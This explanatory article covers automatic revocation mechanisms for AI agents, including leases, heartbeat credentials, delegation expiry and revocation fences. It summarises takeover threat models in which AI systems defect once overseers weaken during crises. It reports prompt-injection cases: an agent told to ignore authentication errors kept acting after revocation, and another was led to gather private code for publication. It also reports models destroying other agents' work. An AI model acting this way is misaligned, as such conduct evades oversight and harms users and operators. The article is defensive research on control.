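# Expiring permissions and automatic revocation for AI agents when no staff are watching

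## What a staff-independent tripwire is and why oversight might need one

A tripwire for an AI system is a preset condition that, when met, automatically restricts or stops the system. For example, a tripwire can cut off a trading program's market access after a set daily loss. A tripwire is staff-independent if it can take effect even when no person is present, attentive or willing to act.

The idea applies mainly to AI agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe these as systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision to pursue complex goals. An agent may merge code, answer customers or move money at three in the morning, yet much of its oversight assumes that somebody will read an alert and act on it. Staff-independent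 tripwires are meant for times when nobody can, such as a public holiday, a strike or a cyberattack that keeps every engineer busy elsewhere. Railways, power grids and web security already rely on such mechanisms. But a tripwire can also trip by mistake when no staff are there to correct it, and it may cut off a service just when people most need it.

### Permissions, credentials and enforcement points

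A permission is a rule that lets a particular agent do a particular thing to a particular resource, such as reading one mailbox or writing to one database. A credential is data (a password, a cryptographic key, a token) that accompanies a request and shows where it comes from. People often confuse the two. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether policy allows the action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for the request it is making.

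The component that refuses a request is called the enforcement point. NIST's *Glossary* distinguishes it from the policy decision point, which applies the relevant policies to decide whether to allow a request. The enforcement point then carries out that decision. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends this split for agents, partly because it lets a security team manage policy centrally. Another reason is that an agent already decides for itself what to try next, so the infrastructure around it needs a separate component to decide whether to allow those attempts. The split also makes a tripwire practical, since a single change at the decision point can change the answer at every enforcement point that relies on it.

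Surapani and colleagues compare six places to put an enforcement point and find a trade-off between how much information it has and how hard it is to bypass. A guard next to the model has access to the task and the proposed action, but an agent can bypass it by reaching its tools another way. A check inside the service that owns the data is much harder to avoid, but it can often identify only the credential holder, not the task. The researchers recommend combining layers. The layer near the resource matters most for a tripwire that has to hold against a misbehaving agent.

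An agent is also easier to cut off if a separate program holds its credentials. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs in which a custodian program keeps the credentials, checks that a grant covers the request and then carries out the operation itself, so the agent never has a reusable key. To cut off the agent, the custodian only has to stop carrying out its requests. If the agent held its own key, every service that accepts the key would have to stop accepting it, because the agent could have made copies.

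Even then, a withdrawal can come too late for actions already under way. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose order is approved and queued. Before a worker program submits the order, new evidence reduces the agent's trading limit. If the worker treats everything in the queue as approved, it will execute a trade the agent no longer has the authority to make. Shajari's remedy is to attach a version number to each approval and have the enforcement point in front of the broker reject any order whose version is outdated. He has tested this only against a simulated broker, but the problem is general, and a tripwire has to reach the last point at which an action can still be stopped.

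### Leases and detectors

Booth and colleagues ask the public, among other things, how to give an agent no more access than it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment. Some of the access will therefore turn out to be excessive, and a person or an automatic mechanism will have to revoke it. The automatic mechanisms fall into two groups.

One staff-independent tripwire is the lease, a permission that ends at a fixed time unless a person or a program renews it. Suppose an agent has write access to a database for eight hours. After eight hours, the enforcement point checks the clock and refuses the agent's next request. This cuts off a harmful agent even if the staff have vanished, but a harmless agent also loses access if its lease isn't renewed. A lease also does nothing to restrain an agent before the end time. An agent that goes wrong at a random moment in an eight-hour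 term has on average four hours left, so a shorter term limits the damage but requires more frequent renewals. Designers of agent systems have started to adapt leases to this trade-off.

The other type is the automated detector, a program that watches for signs of trouble and revokes a permission before its end time. Nobody has to act for a detector to cut access or let it continue, but detectors make two kinds of mistakes. They can restrict a system that was doing nothing wrong (a false trigger) or fail to respond to harmful behaviour (a missed detection). Developers can measure both, and Surapani and colleagues argue that any evaluation should report the rate of false denials alongside the rate of attacks prevented.

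Signs of trouble can come from outside the agent. Shajari imagines a trading agent whose developers tested it on the assumption of orderly markets. If markets become disorderly, the model, its tools and its credentials are unchanged, but the tests no longer support letting it trade alone. His system would then restrict the agent to smaller positions, trades that a human approves, or recommendations only. Each of these is a safe state, the reduced mode that a system enters after a tripwire fires. Shajari acknowledges that writing a requirement into a policy does not guarantee it will be met if software cannot reliably observe it.

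A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence is a reason to stop, and it combines features of both families. It works like a lease that lasts only seconds, and a program usually renews it. When a program does the renewing, the arrangement is only as good as what the program checks first.

All of these mechanisms depend on a component that can fail. The *Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software-security non-profit, points out that an application must either permit or deny each request, so designers have to choose in advance what happens when the component that checks permissions is unavailable. A system that fails closed refuses actions, and one that fails open allows them. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with the identities of software and machines, recommends failing closed for agents, because allowing requests during even a brief outage can let agents use tools unsupervised.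 That seems right, and failing open also gives an attacker, or the agent, a reason to disable the checking service. But when a system fails closed, an outage of that service also stops everything that depends on it. A possible compromise is to refuse only high-risk actions, provided somebody has sorted the actions by risk beforehand.

### The argument from crises

Human approval is the usual safeguard for agents, but it becomes less reliable even on quiet days. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many confirmation requests lead people to approve them mechanically. The argument for a tripwire that doesn't depend on staff rests on a further concern, that overseers are most likely to be absent or overwhelmed when AI systems are most likely to misbehave.

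*What failure looks like* (2019), a post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how oversight could fail with little warning. Machine learning searches through a very large number of possible policies and keeps those that score well in training. Some of those policies might aim at gaining influence, and they would score well too, because doing good work is a good way to gain influence. Early on, such systems make themselves useful and look harmless. People correct the small failures, so there may be no medium-sized failure to warn them. Dependence on automation grows until society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. A system that seeks influence may then gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from further cooperation.

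Christiano expects the collapse to come during a period of "heightened vulnerability", such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A crisis like this provides the initial shock and is also the first moment when recovery becomes impossible. In his scenario, a few automated systems fail in response to the shock. Their failures enlarge the disturbance and push other systems into conditions unlike their training, where they fail too, and frightened people make the disturbance worse.

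In this story, some systems defect because the crisis gives them an opportunity, and others behave unpredictably because the crisis differs from the conditions they were trained in. The second kind of failure doesn't require hidden goals, so even a reader who thinks scheming AI is far-fetched has a reason to want a tripwire that works while the staff are busy.

The defecting part is a variant of the treacherous turn, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Treacherous Turn*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes the standard form, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is strong enough to be unstoppable. The entry attributes the early good behaviour to the AI's "relative weakness", so a turn could also happen if the AI's abilities stayed the same but its overseers grew weaker. If the network went down and the control room emptied, for example,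 the AI could find that nobody was able to stop it.

This version depends on several conditions. Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* groups the prerequisites for a rational takeover attempt into a capacity for planning, goals of the right kind and incentives that favour the attempt. It also assumes that the AI must see some realistic chance of success. A crisis affects only the incentives. The AI would also have to notice that its overseers are weak and tell a real emergency from a test. And the crisis must not damage the AI's prospects more than it weakens the overseers, which is far from obvious when the crisis is a power cut and the AI runs in a data centre.

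The main doubt is whether an AI would have such goals and keep them for long enough. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano finds it very plausible that training would produce influence-seeking behaviour by default, but he writes "I don't know" about how often it would appear, compared with systems that just do what their developers wanted. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether the goals would last. It argues that an AI that bides its time may go through further training, and that there is little reason to expect a hidden goal to survive this unaltered. The AI might try to steer its own training to protect the goal, but the post cites existing work that judges this extremely difficult. Commenting on Christiano's post, Wei Dai also objected that AI risk has so many separate routes that no single story, even a broad one, may cover most of the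 probability. A tripwire built for crises would do little about an AI that gains influence slowly by persuasion.

None of these papers includes an observed case of an AI that waited for its overseers to weaken. The crisis argument justifies treating the chance of harm as higher in an emergency than on an ordinary day, but it does not establish how much higher.

Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems" and argues that they work only while the suppressor understands more than the thing it suppresses. As AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the suppressors must run automatically, and if they rely on machine learning they face the same pressure towards influence-seeking. This worry applies to a detector built from a language model, but not to a clock that compares the time with the end of a lease. It may still apply to the program that renews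 the lease.

### The dead man's switch and the Waterfall accident

The oldest familiar device of this type is the dead man's switch, which stops a machine when its operator lets go. On a train, it is usually a pedal or handle that the driver has to hold in position. In the terms above, the driver continuously renews a lease by holding it, and the safe state is a stationary train.

On 31 January 2003, a Tangara suburban train left Waterfall station, south of Sydney, with 47 passengers and two crew. According to *Waterfall*, the New South Wales Ministry of Transport's final safety investigation report, the driver very probably became incapacitated soon afterwards, and the train kept accelerating at full power. It entered a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h and overturned, killing the driver and six passengers.

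The train had a dead man's system with a pedal that had to be held in a central position. Too little or too much pressure would cut the power and apply the emergency brakes. In principle, the upper limit should have stopped the train if the driver slumped forward. The brakes never came on, although the system's components worked correctly when investigators tested them after the crash.

The investigators then put three police volunteers with the driver's height and body mass into a simulator and had them act incapacitated. A person heavier than 110 kg, with both feet forward on the pedal, held it in position by leg weight alone. The driver had weighed about 118 kg. In supporting measurements on the crashed train and five others, setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, but it then stayed set until the force dropped to between 39 and 54 newtons. The investigators concluded that the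 driver's weight and position probably matched the conditions for defeating the pedal by accident. The separate Special Commission of Inquiry went further and determined that the driver had suffered a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal set. The pedal could not distinguish an alert driver from the weight of an incapacitated one.

People had foreseen this missed detection. In November 1988, the year the trains entered service, an instructor reported that the weight of his legs would hold the pedal. The manufacturer conceded in March 1991 that this was theoretically possible for a driver above 115 kg. The NSW Ministry of Transport found no evidence that anyone had improved the safety function in the following years. A check that people have to satisfy all day also gives them a motive to bypass it, and some drivers deliberately defeated the pedal by wedging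 a flagstick under the desk. All 29 cars in a random sample had wear marks consistent with this practice, though maintenance crews may have made some of them.

The guard, at the other end of the train, was also a backup and could have applied the emergency brake. He had no training in recognising a runaway train, was probably very tired, and worked in a culture that discouraged guards from challenging drivers. By the time he realised something was wrong, it was too late. His case illustrates why people want a mechanism that does not need staff to act, even though the mechanism on this train failed too.

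A vigilance control applies the brakes unless the driver performs some task or acknowledges a warning within a set time, which a limp leg cannot do. A study for the Special Commission concluded that the kind of vigilance control fitted to another fleet would have prevented the accident. The NSW Ministry of Transport still declined to call it a fully reliable substitute, because a train can reach overturning speed in less time than the shortest warning cycle. Reform took a long time. *Waterfall rail accident*, a page from the Australian rail safety regulator, ONRSR, records that regulators kept issuing quarterly progress reports on the Special Commission's recommendations until 2020.

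Software can have the same weakness as the pedal. A heartbeat sent by an agent's own process shows only that the process is running, which is also true when the agent is misbehaving. Similarly, a script that renews a lease every hour shows only that the script works. To be more reliable than the pedal, a renewal has to depend on the condition overseers care about, such as a named person having read and approved the agent's recent log, and be hard to produce any other way.

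### When a tripwire pays

Whether a tripwire is worth having comes down to a comparison of expected values. Take some period, say a day. Let p be the chance that the agent behaves harmfully in that period, d the share of such behaviour that the tripwire detects, and L the harm that a detection averts. Let f be the chance of a false trigger in the same period and C the cost of the outage that follows. The tripwire pays when

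p · d · L > f · C

The left side is the expected harm averted, and the right side is the expected loss from stopping a system that was doing nothing wrong. The figures below are illustrative and in arbitrary units.

| | Normal times | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of harmful behaviour | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| d, detection rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| L, harm averted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| f, chance of a false trigger | 0.01 | 0.3 |
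| C, cost of the outage | 10 | 200 |
| p · d · L, expected benefit | 0.8 | 8 |
| f · C, expected cost | 0.1 | 60 |

In normal times the tripwire prevents more expected harm than it causes, 0.8 against 0.1. In the crisis the agent is ten times as likely to do harm, as the crisis argument implies, but the tripwire causes more expected harm than it prevents, 60 against 8. Solving the inequality for p gives the break-even point, f · C / (d · L), which is 0.000125 in normal times and 0.075 in the crisis. The tripwire is therefore worth using in the crisis only if the chance of harmful behaviour exceeds 7.5 per cent. A tenfold rise in that chance is too small to offset a 600-fold rise in the break-even point.

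The jump in f and C is an assumption, but there are reasons to expect it. Detectors, like agents, meet unfamiliar conditions in a crisis, and they will mistake some unfamiliar activity for harmful activity. Leases expire because the people who renew them are elsewhere. The service is also more valuable during a crisis. If many agents share one detector, a false trigger may stop them all at once, which would itself be the kind of correlated automation failure the safeguard is meant to prevent.

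With the other crisis figures held fixed, the tripwire is worth having if the chance of a false trigger is below 4 per cent, or if the harm from an outage is below about 27. A designer might get the outage harm that low with a gentler safe state, such as read-only access instead of a full stop, though this may also avert less of the harm the tripwire is meant to prevent.

People who find Christiano's scenario convincing will object to the value of L, and the result does depend on it. If L is raised to 10,000, the crisis comparison becomes 80 against 60 in favour of the tripwire. L would be larger still for a catastrophe with no recovery. But multiplying a guessed probability by an enormous loss will justify almost any tripwire, and when the service dispatches ambulances, C has no natural upper limit either.

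The value of p may also depend on the tripwire. If Carlsmith is right that a scheming AI needs a realistic chance of success before it acts, a tripwire that stays in force during emergencies lowers that chance and deters some attempts, which never show up as detections. An operator who follows the table and suspends the tripwire in every emergency removes this deterrent in the situations the crisis argument concerns. The true p might then be well above the 0.01 that made suspension look sensible. Operators can estimate f and C from test runs and past outages, but they have no comparable record for p in a crisis. On these figures, the decision depends on whether p is closer to 1 per cent or 7.5 per cent.

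## Permission leases designed for AI agents

### File caches and the time bound

Leases come from research on shared file servers in the 1980s. Workstations without disks fetched files from a server and kept local copies to save time, but a copy went out of date if somebody changed the original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that the server hand out each copy with a promise that lasts for a fixed time.

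Their example is a workstation that runs the typesetting program LaTeX. On the first run, it fetches the program file and receives a lease of, say, ten seconds. During that time nobody can change the file without the workstation's approval, so the workstation can reuse its copy without checking. After ten seconds, it has to renew the lease before using the copy again. If someone installs a new version of LaTeX during the lease, the server requests approval from every leaseholder and delays the change until each has replied or its lease has expired.

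A crashed workstation can therefore delay the change by at most ten seconds, and the server doesn't need to find out what happened to it. If the server itself crashes and loses its list of leases, it only has to wait for the longest term it ever granted, by which time all the old leases will have expired.

The alternative is to send a message whenever something changes, as the Andrew file system did. If a message didn't get through, the server made the change anyway, and the workstation could keep using the old file until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Revoking an agent's permission by sending notices has the same weakness.

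The time limit on a lease is easy to derive. Suppose the issuer, the component that grants and renews leases, makes its last renewal at time t₀ for a term T, and stamps the lease with the end time t₀ + T. The enforcement point accepts requests until its own clock reaches that time. If its clock can be wrong by up to ε, the worst case is a clock that runs ε behind, because it reaches the end time ε too late. So for any request accepted at true time t,

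t < t₀ + T + ε

After its last renewal, the agent keeps its authority for at most the lease term plus the clock error. In Gray and Cheriton's design, the workstation holding the lease stops using it early, because it subtracts the lease's delivery time and an allowance for clock error, ε, from the term. An enforcement point could also end the lease early, but it would then refuse some valid requests.

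This bound starts at the last renewal, which may be long after the agent started to misbehave. If a program keeps renewing the lease, the bound never takes effect. Gray and Cheriton could also trust the workstation to check its own lease, but with an AI agent, the clock, the renewal key and the enforcement point must all be outside the agent's reach.

Lengthening a lease's term saves fewer renewals the longer the term already is. Going from one second to ten saves 3,240 renewals an hour, but going from ten seconds to sixty saves only another 300. Gray and Cheriton found a similar pattern when they simulated leases on a recorded trace of one machine recompiling software. A ten-second term cut the traffic needed to keep copies current to a tenth of what it was when the machine checked at every use. The server's total load was only 4.5 per cent higher than with leases that never expired. They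 used a mathematical model for several machines sharing files.

They also suggested a shortcut for widely used files that rarely change. The server regularly broadcasts a lease renewal to all workstations. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the next broadcast and waits for the existing leases to expire. A recent design for AI agents revokes permissions in much the same way.

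### Heartbeat credentials

Agents that work on large tasks often start other agents to do parts of them. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software. Midway through, the assistant begins writing patches with security flaws, and the operator shuts it down. But the sub-agents hold hour-long access tokens from OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access, and can keep deploying bad code until the tokens expire. Deochake, who works at the security company SentinelOne, calls these sub-agents zombie agents.

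In his design, a sub-agent's credential works only if its parent, the agent that started it, has sent a recent heartbeat.

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and ties the sub-agent's credential to the parent's own heartbeat key.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs a short message that contains the number of the current ten-second interval, and sends it to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent calls a tool, the service behind the tool sends it a random number. The sub-agent signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
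4. The service checks that the heartbeat is at most three intervals old, that the parent signed it, that the credential belongs to this parent, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid.

For the last step, the service needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so it can refuse a zombie agent even when it has lost contact with every central server. When the operator stops the parent, no shutdown message has to reach the sub-agents. A parent can also cut off one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats.

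A heartbeat from the start of a 10-second interval passes the check during that interval and the next three, for a total of 40 seconds. Deochake writes the bound as W_max + Δh + ε, where W_max is the maximum age of a heartbeat (30 seconds), Δh is the interval between heartbeats (10 seconds) and ε is the clock error. If the service's clock runs 30 seconds behind, the bound rises to 70 seconds. If it runs ahead, heartbeats look older than they are, so the service cuts off harmless agents too.

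Deochake tested the design on one workstation with several heartbeat settings. The table compares the time until the last agent lost access with the bound for each setting, leaving out clock error.

| Test | Bound | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| One parent, heartbeat every second | 5 s | 4.68 s |
| One parent, heartbeat every 2 seconds | 8 s | 7.8 s |
| One parent, heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 s | 39.2 s |
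| Chain of three levels | 8 s | 8.16 s |
| Five workers running GPT-4o-mini | 20 s | 11.9 s |
| 49 agents on four levels | 20 s | 16.0 s |

The three-level chain exceeded its bound by 0.16 seconds, though Deochake counts it as a pass. He proved the bound by hand and leaves a machine-checked proof to future work.

The five workers used a real language model to review code and query databases. After Deochake killed the agent in charge, they made another 48 tool calls before losing access. With hour-long OAuth tokens, the same setup produced 175 calls in about 45 seconds, and the workers could have continued for most of an hour. He also planted an instruction telling one worker to ignore authentication errors. When the only safeguard was a set of safety rules in the agent's own software, the worker made 20 more calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it attempted ten calls and the service refused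 them all.

This is a large improvement, but 48 calls are still enough to do serious damage. Deochake claims a 90-fold reduction by comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token, but the reduction is 7.5-fold when compared with the five-minute certificates he also considers.

The figures for false triggers come only from simulation. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents and dropped heartbeats at random. Services wrongly refused 0.15 per cent of requests when 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost, and 1.24 per cent when 30 per cent were lost. The rates are low because a sub-agent loses access only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which rarely happens if each loss is independent. In a real outage, losses come together. A second simulation, in which agents pass heartbeats on to one another, gives some idea of the effect. When each agent forwarded to three others, about 11 per cent of agents were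 in parts of the network that no heartbeat reached, and about the same share of requests was wrongly refused. Forwarding to five others removed the problem, but only in a fixed network that no agent joined or left.

If heartbeats stop arriving, a healthy group of agents freezes after 40 seconds. Deochake calls this unacceptable for critical work and proposes that parents sign some heartbeats in advance, or that services allow a grace period. Both measures let a zombie agent act for longer. If a parent hands out an hour's worth of heartbeats, its sub-agents may be able to act for another hour after it stops.

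The design also does not detect misconduct. The total exposure is the time it takes a person or a system to notice the problem and stop the parent, plus the 40 seconds. Until it is stopped, a misbehaving parent keeps signing heartbeats, much as the driver's leg kept holding the pedal at Waterfall. Anyone who steals the parent's heartbeat key can sign them too, and services would then need a network message telling them to reject the key. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) accepts heartbeat credentials as a way to cut off a whole line of agents, provided these assumptions about clocks and keys hold.

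### Shorter leases for more powerful permissions

Heartbeat credentials treat all permissions alike, so an agent keeps the power to delete a database for as long as the power to read it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose shorter leases for more powerful permissions. An agent permanently holds a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more, within limits that its owner sets. The maximum lease for a permission x is

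ℓ_max(x) = L / w(x)

where L is a constant and w(x) is a weight for the kind of operation. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or access rights. If L is 60 minutes, a read permission lasts for up to 60 minutes, a write permission for 20 and an administrative one for less than 7. Weight multiplied by maximum time is the same for every permission, so an agent that borrows a more dangerous one has to come back for renewal sooner. The weights are a choice by administrators and do not measure expected loss.

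Borrowing also uses up a budget that refills over time. The rate per minute depends on the weight of the permissions, and it rises when an agent makes many requests in a short time or gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main example of such a combination is handling untrusted input, reading private data and being able to send information out, because someone could plant an instruction in the input that makes the agent publish the data. An agent with one of these three properties uses the budget at 1.5 times the basic rate, an agent with two uses it at three times the basic rate, and no agent can borrow a permission that would give it all three. A borrowed permission ends when its lease expires, the agent gives it back or the budget runs out.

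Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the scheme with a simulated coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, refilled at 5 units a minute. In an ordinary task, the agent must fix a failing build. It reads the code for six minutes, borrows write access for another six and then returns both permissions, having used 93 units in total. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240.

In a second task, the agent reads a public message with a planted instruction to collect its user's private code and publish it. It starts borrowing read access to one private repository a minute. After eight repositories, the budget can't cover a ninth, so the system sends the owner one request for the rest. The owner doesn't answer, and the request lapses after 30 minutes. Meanwhile the budget runs out, and the agent loses access to all eight repositories after holding each for 11 to 18 minutes.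 Its attempts to publish the code fail because publishing would complete the forbidden combination.

The leases did not help stop this attack. The eight read leases still had 42 to 49 minutes to run when the budget ended them, and an agent can copy a repository in much less than 11 minutes. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme limits exposure but not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. For actions that can't be undone, they recommend either banning them outright or requiring approval for each use.

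All of these numbers come from a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, and its creators warn against reading them as empirical results. They don't know whether agents would respond to the prices at all, and they propose an experiment to find out. Even if agents ignore the prices, an agent returns to its baseline if the issuer grants nothing new. This takes as long as the longest remaining lease, plus the time a revocation takes to spread. The guarantee assumes that the agent has no route to a resource that bypasses the issuer, such as a forgotten credential inside a tool.

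An attacker can also make the agent waste its budget so that legitimate work stops. Parkinson and colleagues describe this as an attack on availability, not a safety failure. That seems fair for a coding assistant, but when people depend on the agent in an emergency, losing it may be the greater danger.

### Leases that agents pass on

An agent that holds a lease may pass some of its authority on to a sub-agent, which may pass some of that on again. Most designs for this share the rule that a delegated permission cannot outlast the permission it came from. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) states it as an inequality between end times:

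t_end(child) ≤ t_end(parent)

In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, a token fails a cryptographic check if it expires later than its parent. *AIP* also limits chains to three delegations by default, and sub-agents typically receive tokens that last minutes. *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026), a draft internet specification, has the same expiry rule.

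To see what the rule achieves, take a chain of three agents with 60-second leases. Suppose first that each delegation restarts the clock and each agent delegates just before its own lease ends.

| Agent | Receives its lease | Lease ends if the clock restarts | Lease ends if it inherits the first expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | at 0 s | 60 s | 60 s |
| Second | just before 60 s | just before 120 s | 60 s |
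| Third | just before 120 s | just before 180 s | 60 s |

The receipt times apply to the restarting clock. Under the other rule, all three agents have to receive their leases within the first 60 seconds, and they all lose them together. With n levels and a term T, exposure is up to nT if the clock restarts and T if it doesn't, plus clock error in both cases. Designers have to word the rule carefully, because if it said only that a child's lease may not be longer than its parent's, it would allow the 180-second chain, in which every lease lasts 60 seconds.

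Inherited expiry can leave harmless agents too little time to work. Under a 60-second lease, a sub-agent that starts at second 50 has only ten seconds. To give it more time, somebody has to renew the first lease and pass the new end time down the chain, or make the first lease longer.

The rule also doesn't help much when an operator revokes a lease early. If the operator revokes the first agent's lease at second 10, a sub-agent with an inherited end time still has 50 seconds. *AgentCap* (2026) closes this gap by checking every link in the chain for revocation each time an agent presents its token. The enforcement point therefore needs current information about revocations, which it may not have during a network failure. *AOS* accepts that revocation may be slow to reach a disconnected task and has designers write down the longest delay they will tolerate.

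*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a system that gives an agent only the unexpired permissions held by every member of its delegation chain. In tests of the core software, delegated authority narrowed correctly in every trial. Tallam supports the general guarantees with structural arguments and does not claim a formal proof.

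Deochake's test with 49 agents provides the best measurement of how quickly a chain of agents loses access. After he killed the agent at the top, the slowest agents on the three levels below lost access after 16.0, 16.0 and 15.4 seconds, which suggests that delays did not add up from one level to the next. Parkinson and colleagues leave delegation of elastic leases as an open problem, because sub-agents that share a budget might together hold more authority than any one of them could alone.

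### Actions that continue after expiry

An expired lease prevents an agent from making new requests, but it may have no effect on requests that other systems have already accepted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a case in which an agent's work continues even though the operator does everything right. Before the shutdown, the agent puts a job in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task and receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its process has ended. But a worker program on another machine can still pick up the queued job and turn the reservation into a purchase.

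Each of the operator's three checks covers only part of the problem. A cancellation message shows only that one system received the request to stop. Work on other machines may continue after a process ends. Revoking a token blocks that token, but the agent may have already used it to create other credentials or start a job that runs without checking the token again. The same gaps remain when a lease expires. Sub-agents may also keep running, and they can still act if they have their own credentials.

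The obvious remedy, shutting down everything the agent has touched, can also do harm. In Zhu and Wang's example, the worker program also serves a second customer, who is entitled to its work. Shutting the program down would be a false trigger for that customer, but leaving it running would let the first agent's job go through.

The solution has three stages. First, a central record retires the agent's original grant, so nobody can issue new permissions under it. Second, every service that can carry out a lasting action installs a fence, a check that rejects anything still relying on the retired grant. Third, the system accounts for every job, credential and message that existed when the grant ended. Work that has independent permission from someone else can continue after a fresh authorization. The third stage has to include messages in transit between services, because one service may correctly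 report that it has nothing left to send, and another that it has received nothing, while a job is still on its way between them.

The system then reports that the grant can cause no further actions, that some work is still active, or that the status is unknown. If a service provides no information, the status remains unknown however long the operator waits. This is a sensible precaution for a tripwire, since inactivity is weak evidence that an agent has stopped.

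Zhu and Wang tested a small version of the system on 17 local cases, with simulated services instead of real providers. In two cases they only cancelled the task, and the late action went through both times. In another they retired the grant but installed no fence, and the action still went through. With both measures in place, the fence rejected the action in both cases tested. It also rejected the action after a restart and when a second process was using outdated records. A separate checking program confirmed all 17 outcomes and rejected 44 records the researchers had falsified. The results for several providers working together are proofs on paper, which assume that every provider cooperates and that the system has a complete list of the places where an action could happen.

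Shajari's version numbers for trading orders, described above, are a simple fence of this kind. A fence cannot reverse an action that a service completed before installing the fence. Parkinson and colleagues likewise note that requests already under way will finish under a revoked credential.

A lease can also expire while its holder is healthy, if the holder misses a renewal. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses leases to prevent agents from destroying one another's work. An agent that depends on a file or a network port holds a lease on it, and other agents cannot take it over while the lease is active and its holder is healthy. The researchers tested two small language models on 60 invented conflicts. When only a prompt told the models to preserve existing work, they destroyed it in 73.3 per cent of cases. With LeaseGuard they never did, and their completion rate for their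 own tasks fell only from 95.0 to 91.7 per cent. In a separate stress test, however, a healthy program that missed a renewal lost its protection, and another agent could then destroy its work. The researchers recommend checking whether the holder is still running before giving the resource to another agent.

### Renewal by a program or by a person

In most of these designs, software renews the lease. *Australian AI agents need expiration dates, not just permissions*, an August 2026 opinion piece in Cyber Daily, proposes that a person renew it instead. Every agent in regular use would have an "authority lease" that names a human owner, describes the agent's purpose in ordinary language, and lists the systems, data and actions open to the agent. The lease also states the date the agent's authority ends and the evidence the owner needs to renew it, such as error rates and security alerts.

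The piece suggests starting with three agents and 30-day leases. Five days before the end, the owner answers four questions:

- Is the original purpose still valid?
- Does the agent still need all of its permissions?
- When did people have to step in, or make exceptions?
- What would happen to the business if the agent acted wrongly tomorrow?

The organisation then counts how many permissions the owners removed and how many agents had no clear owner. The proposal includes no trial data. Any trial should also record how much work the reviews create, since Surapani and colleagues list user burden among the measures such mechanisms need.

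The 30-day authority lease and the ten-second heartbeat solve different problems. A heartbeat shows that a server is running and holds the right key, but only the owner's renewal requires a person to decide whether the agent should continue. If everyone leaves the office and the parent agent stays online, heartbeats will keep its sub-agents authorised indefinitely, while the authority lease will lapse within 30 days. But a 30-day lease would let a harmful agent keep its permissions for another 15 days on average, which is far too long. A person couldn't renew leases on the faster schedule either, because a 40-second lease would require 2,160 decisions a day for each agent.

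A designer could combine the short leases with the owner's longer one by making the owner's lease the parent of all the others. Programs would renew the short leases every few seconds, but never past the date the owner set. Sub-agents would lose access within a minute if an operator stopped the parent agent, and the parent agent itself would lose access within a month if nobody reviewed it.

The combination also has the weaknesses of both. A failure in the renewal service could stop healthy agents within a minute, and an owner may approve each renewal out of habit without looking at the evidence. If many leases end on the same day while their owners are away, the organisation could lose all those agents at once. Staggered end dates and a deputy for each owner would reduce that risk, though a deputy who knows little about an agent is more likely to approve its renewal without a proper review.

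## Expired web certificates during the 2018–19 US government shutdown

Secure websites have depended for decades on a kind of lease called a web certificate, a signed file that ties a website's name to a cryptographic key. During the shutdown in the winter of 2018–19, the US government sent home some of the people who renewed these certificates. When a browser opens a secure page, it checks that a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers trust, has signed the site's certificate. Without this check, somebody running a fake wifi hotspot could pose as the user's bank. Certificates expire because the facts in them go stale, for example when a domain changes hands, and because a thief who copies the site's private key can use the certificate as well as the owner can. The certificate authority is the issuer of the lease, and the browser is the enforcement point, which needs only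 a clock to check whether a certificate has expired.

### The lapsed .gov certificates

Parts of the US government shut down on 22 December 2018, after Congress and President Trump failed to agree on a budget. In January, with about 400,000 federal employees on furlough, the internet services company Netcraft found that more than 80 certificates on .gov sites had expired. The sites belonged to NASA, the Department of Justice and the Court of Appeals, among others, and included payment portals and remote access services. SecurityWeek later reported that more than 130 certificates had expired, including one for a White House subdomain on 15 January.

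Whether visitors could get past an expired certificate depended on whether the site was already on the "preload list", which browser makers maintain of sites that browsers may only open over a secure connection. If a site on the list has an expired certificate, Chrome and Firefox hide the button that lets a user continue past the warning, so nobody can reach the site. This happened to a Department of Justice site and, as iTnews' *US .gov sites dropping like flies as certs expire* reported, to manufacturing.gov. Only a handful of the affected sites were on the list, and most of the others showed a warning that users could click through.

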